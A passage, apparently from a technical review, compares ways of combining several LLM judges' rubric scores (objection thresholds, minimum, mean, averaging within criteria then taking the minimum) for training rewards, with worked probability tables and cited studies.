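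Discarding disputed scores may often remove correct ones. Across four runs with two judges, RaRE dropped 25% of responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score for 99.6% of those dropped. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini applying the rubrics more leniently. The filter therefore removed many responses because one judge was consistently stricter than the other, and some of the stricter scores were correct. They warn that the filter could discard cases in which only one judge notices a safety problem.

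How much this matters depends on how easily judges notice the fault. Suppose five judges each independently notice a particular fault 30% of the time and wrongly object to a good response 10% of the time.

| Reject the response if | Rejects the faulty response | Rejects a good response | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge objects | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| At least one of five objects (minimum) | 83% | 41% | 0.42 |
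| At least two of five object | 47% | 8% | 0.39 |
| At least three of five object (majority) | 16% | 0.9% | 0.15 |

A majority vote is worse than a single judge here because most judges usually miss the fault. Taking the minimum score gives the highest Youden's index but rejects 41% of good responses. Requiring two objections gives nearly as high an index and rejects far fewer good responses.

### Averaging within criteria and taking the minimum across them

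A compromise is to average several judgments of the same criterion and then take the minimum across criteria. Averaging reduces random error when the judges are estimating the same thing. Taking the minimum still prevents good style from compensating for a dangerous mistake.

Suppose five judges each score five criteria, and all 25 scores have independent errors with an SD of 1. One response deserves a 7 on every criterion. Another deserves a 3 for safety and a 7 for everything else.

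| Rule | Sound response | Unsafe response | Average gap | SD of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 25 scores | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Minimum of all 25 scores | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| Average within criteria, then minimum | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.54 |

The two-level rule separates the responses best relative to its noise, and the sound response loses 0.5 points to random error instead of 2.0. This benefit would shrink if the judges' errors were correlated. With a correlation of 0.4 on each criterion, the sound response would lose 0.8 points.

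None of the training experiments described so far compares this design with a plain mean or minimum of the same scores, so the case for it is an inference. The system built by Yu and colleagues comes closest. It takes the median score within each criterion and applies a veto for essential criteria. But it uses the median only to produce reference grades for training another judge, and the experiments do not separate the effect of the median from that of the veto. The medical study *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the opposite order, requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group and then adding up the groups.

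*EvoLM* offers weak evidence that identifying essential criteria helps. Its policies averaged 69.5% when the instructions for writing rubrics asked for a "dealbreaker" criterion and 67.6% when they did not. The two sets of instructions also differed in the number of criteria and the scoring levels, so the dealbreaker may not explain the gain.

This design has the problems of both rules. Averaging within a criterion can still hide a fault that only one judge noticed. If only one of the five judges had given the unsafe response a 3 for safety and the others had given it a 7, the average would be 6.2, close to the majority's score. For a critical criterion, a developer could count objections instead of averaging and reject the response if two judges object. Taking the minimum across criteria still requires comparable scales. A pass mark for each essential criterion avoids comparing the scales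 directly, but the developer has to set each mark using responses of known quality.
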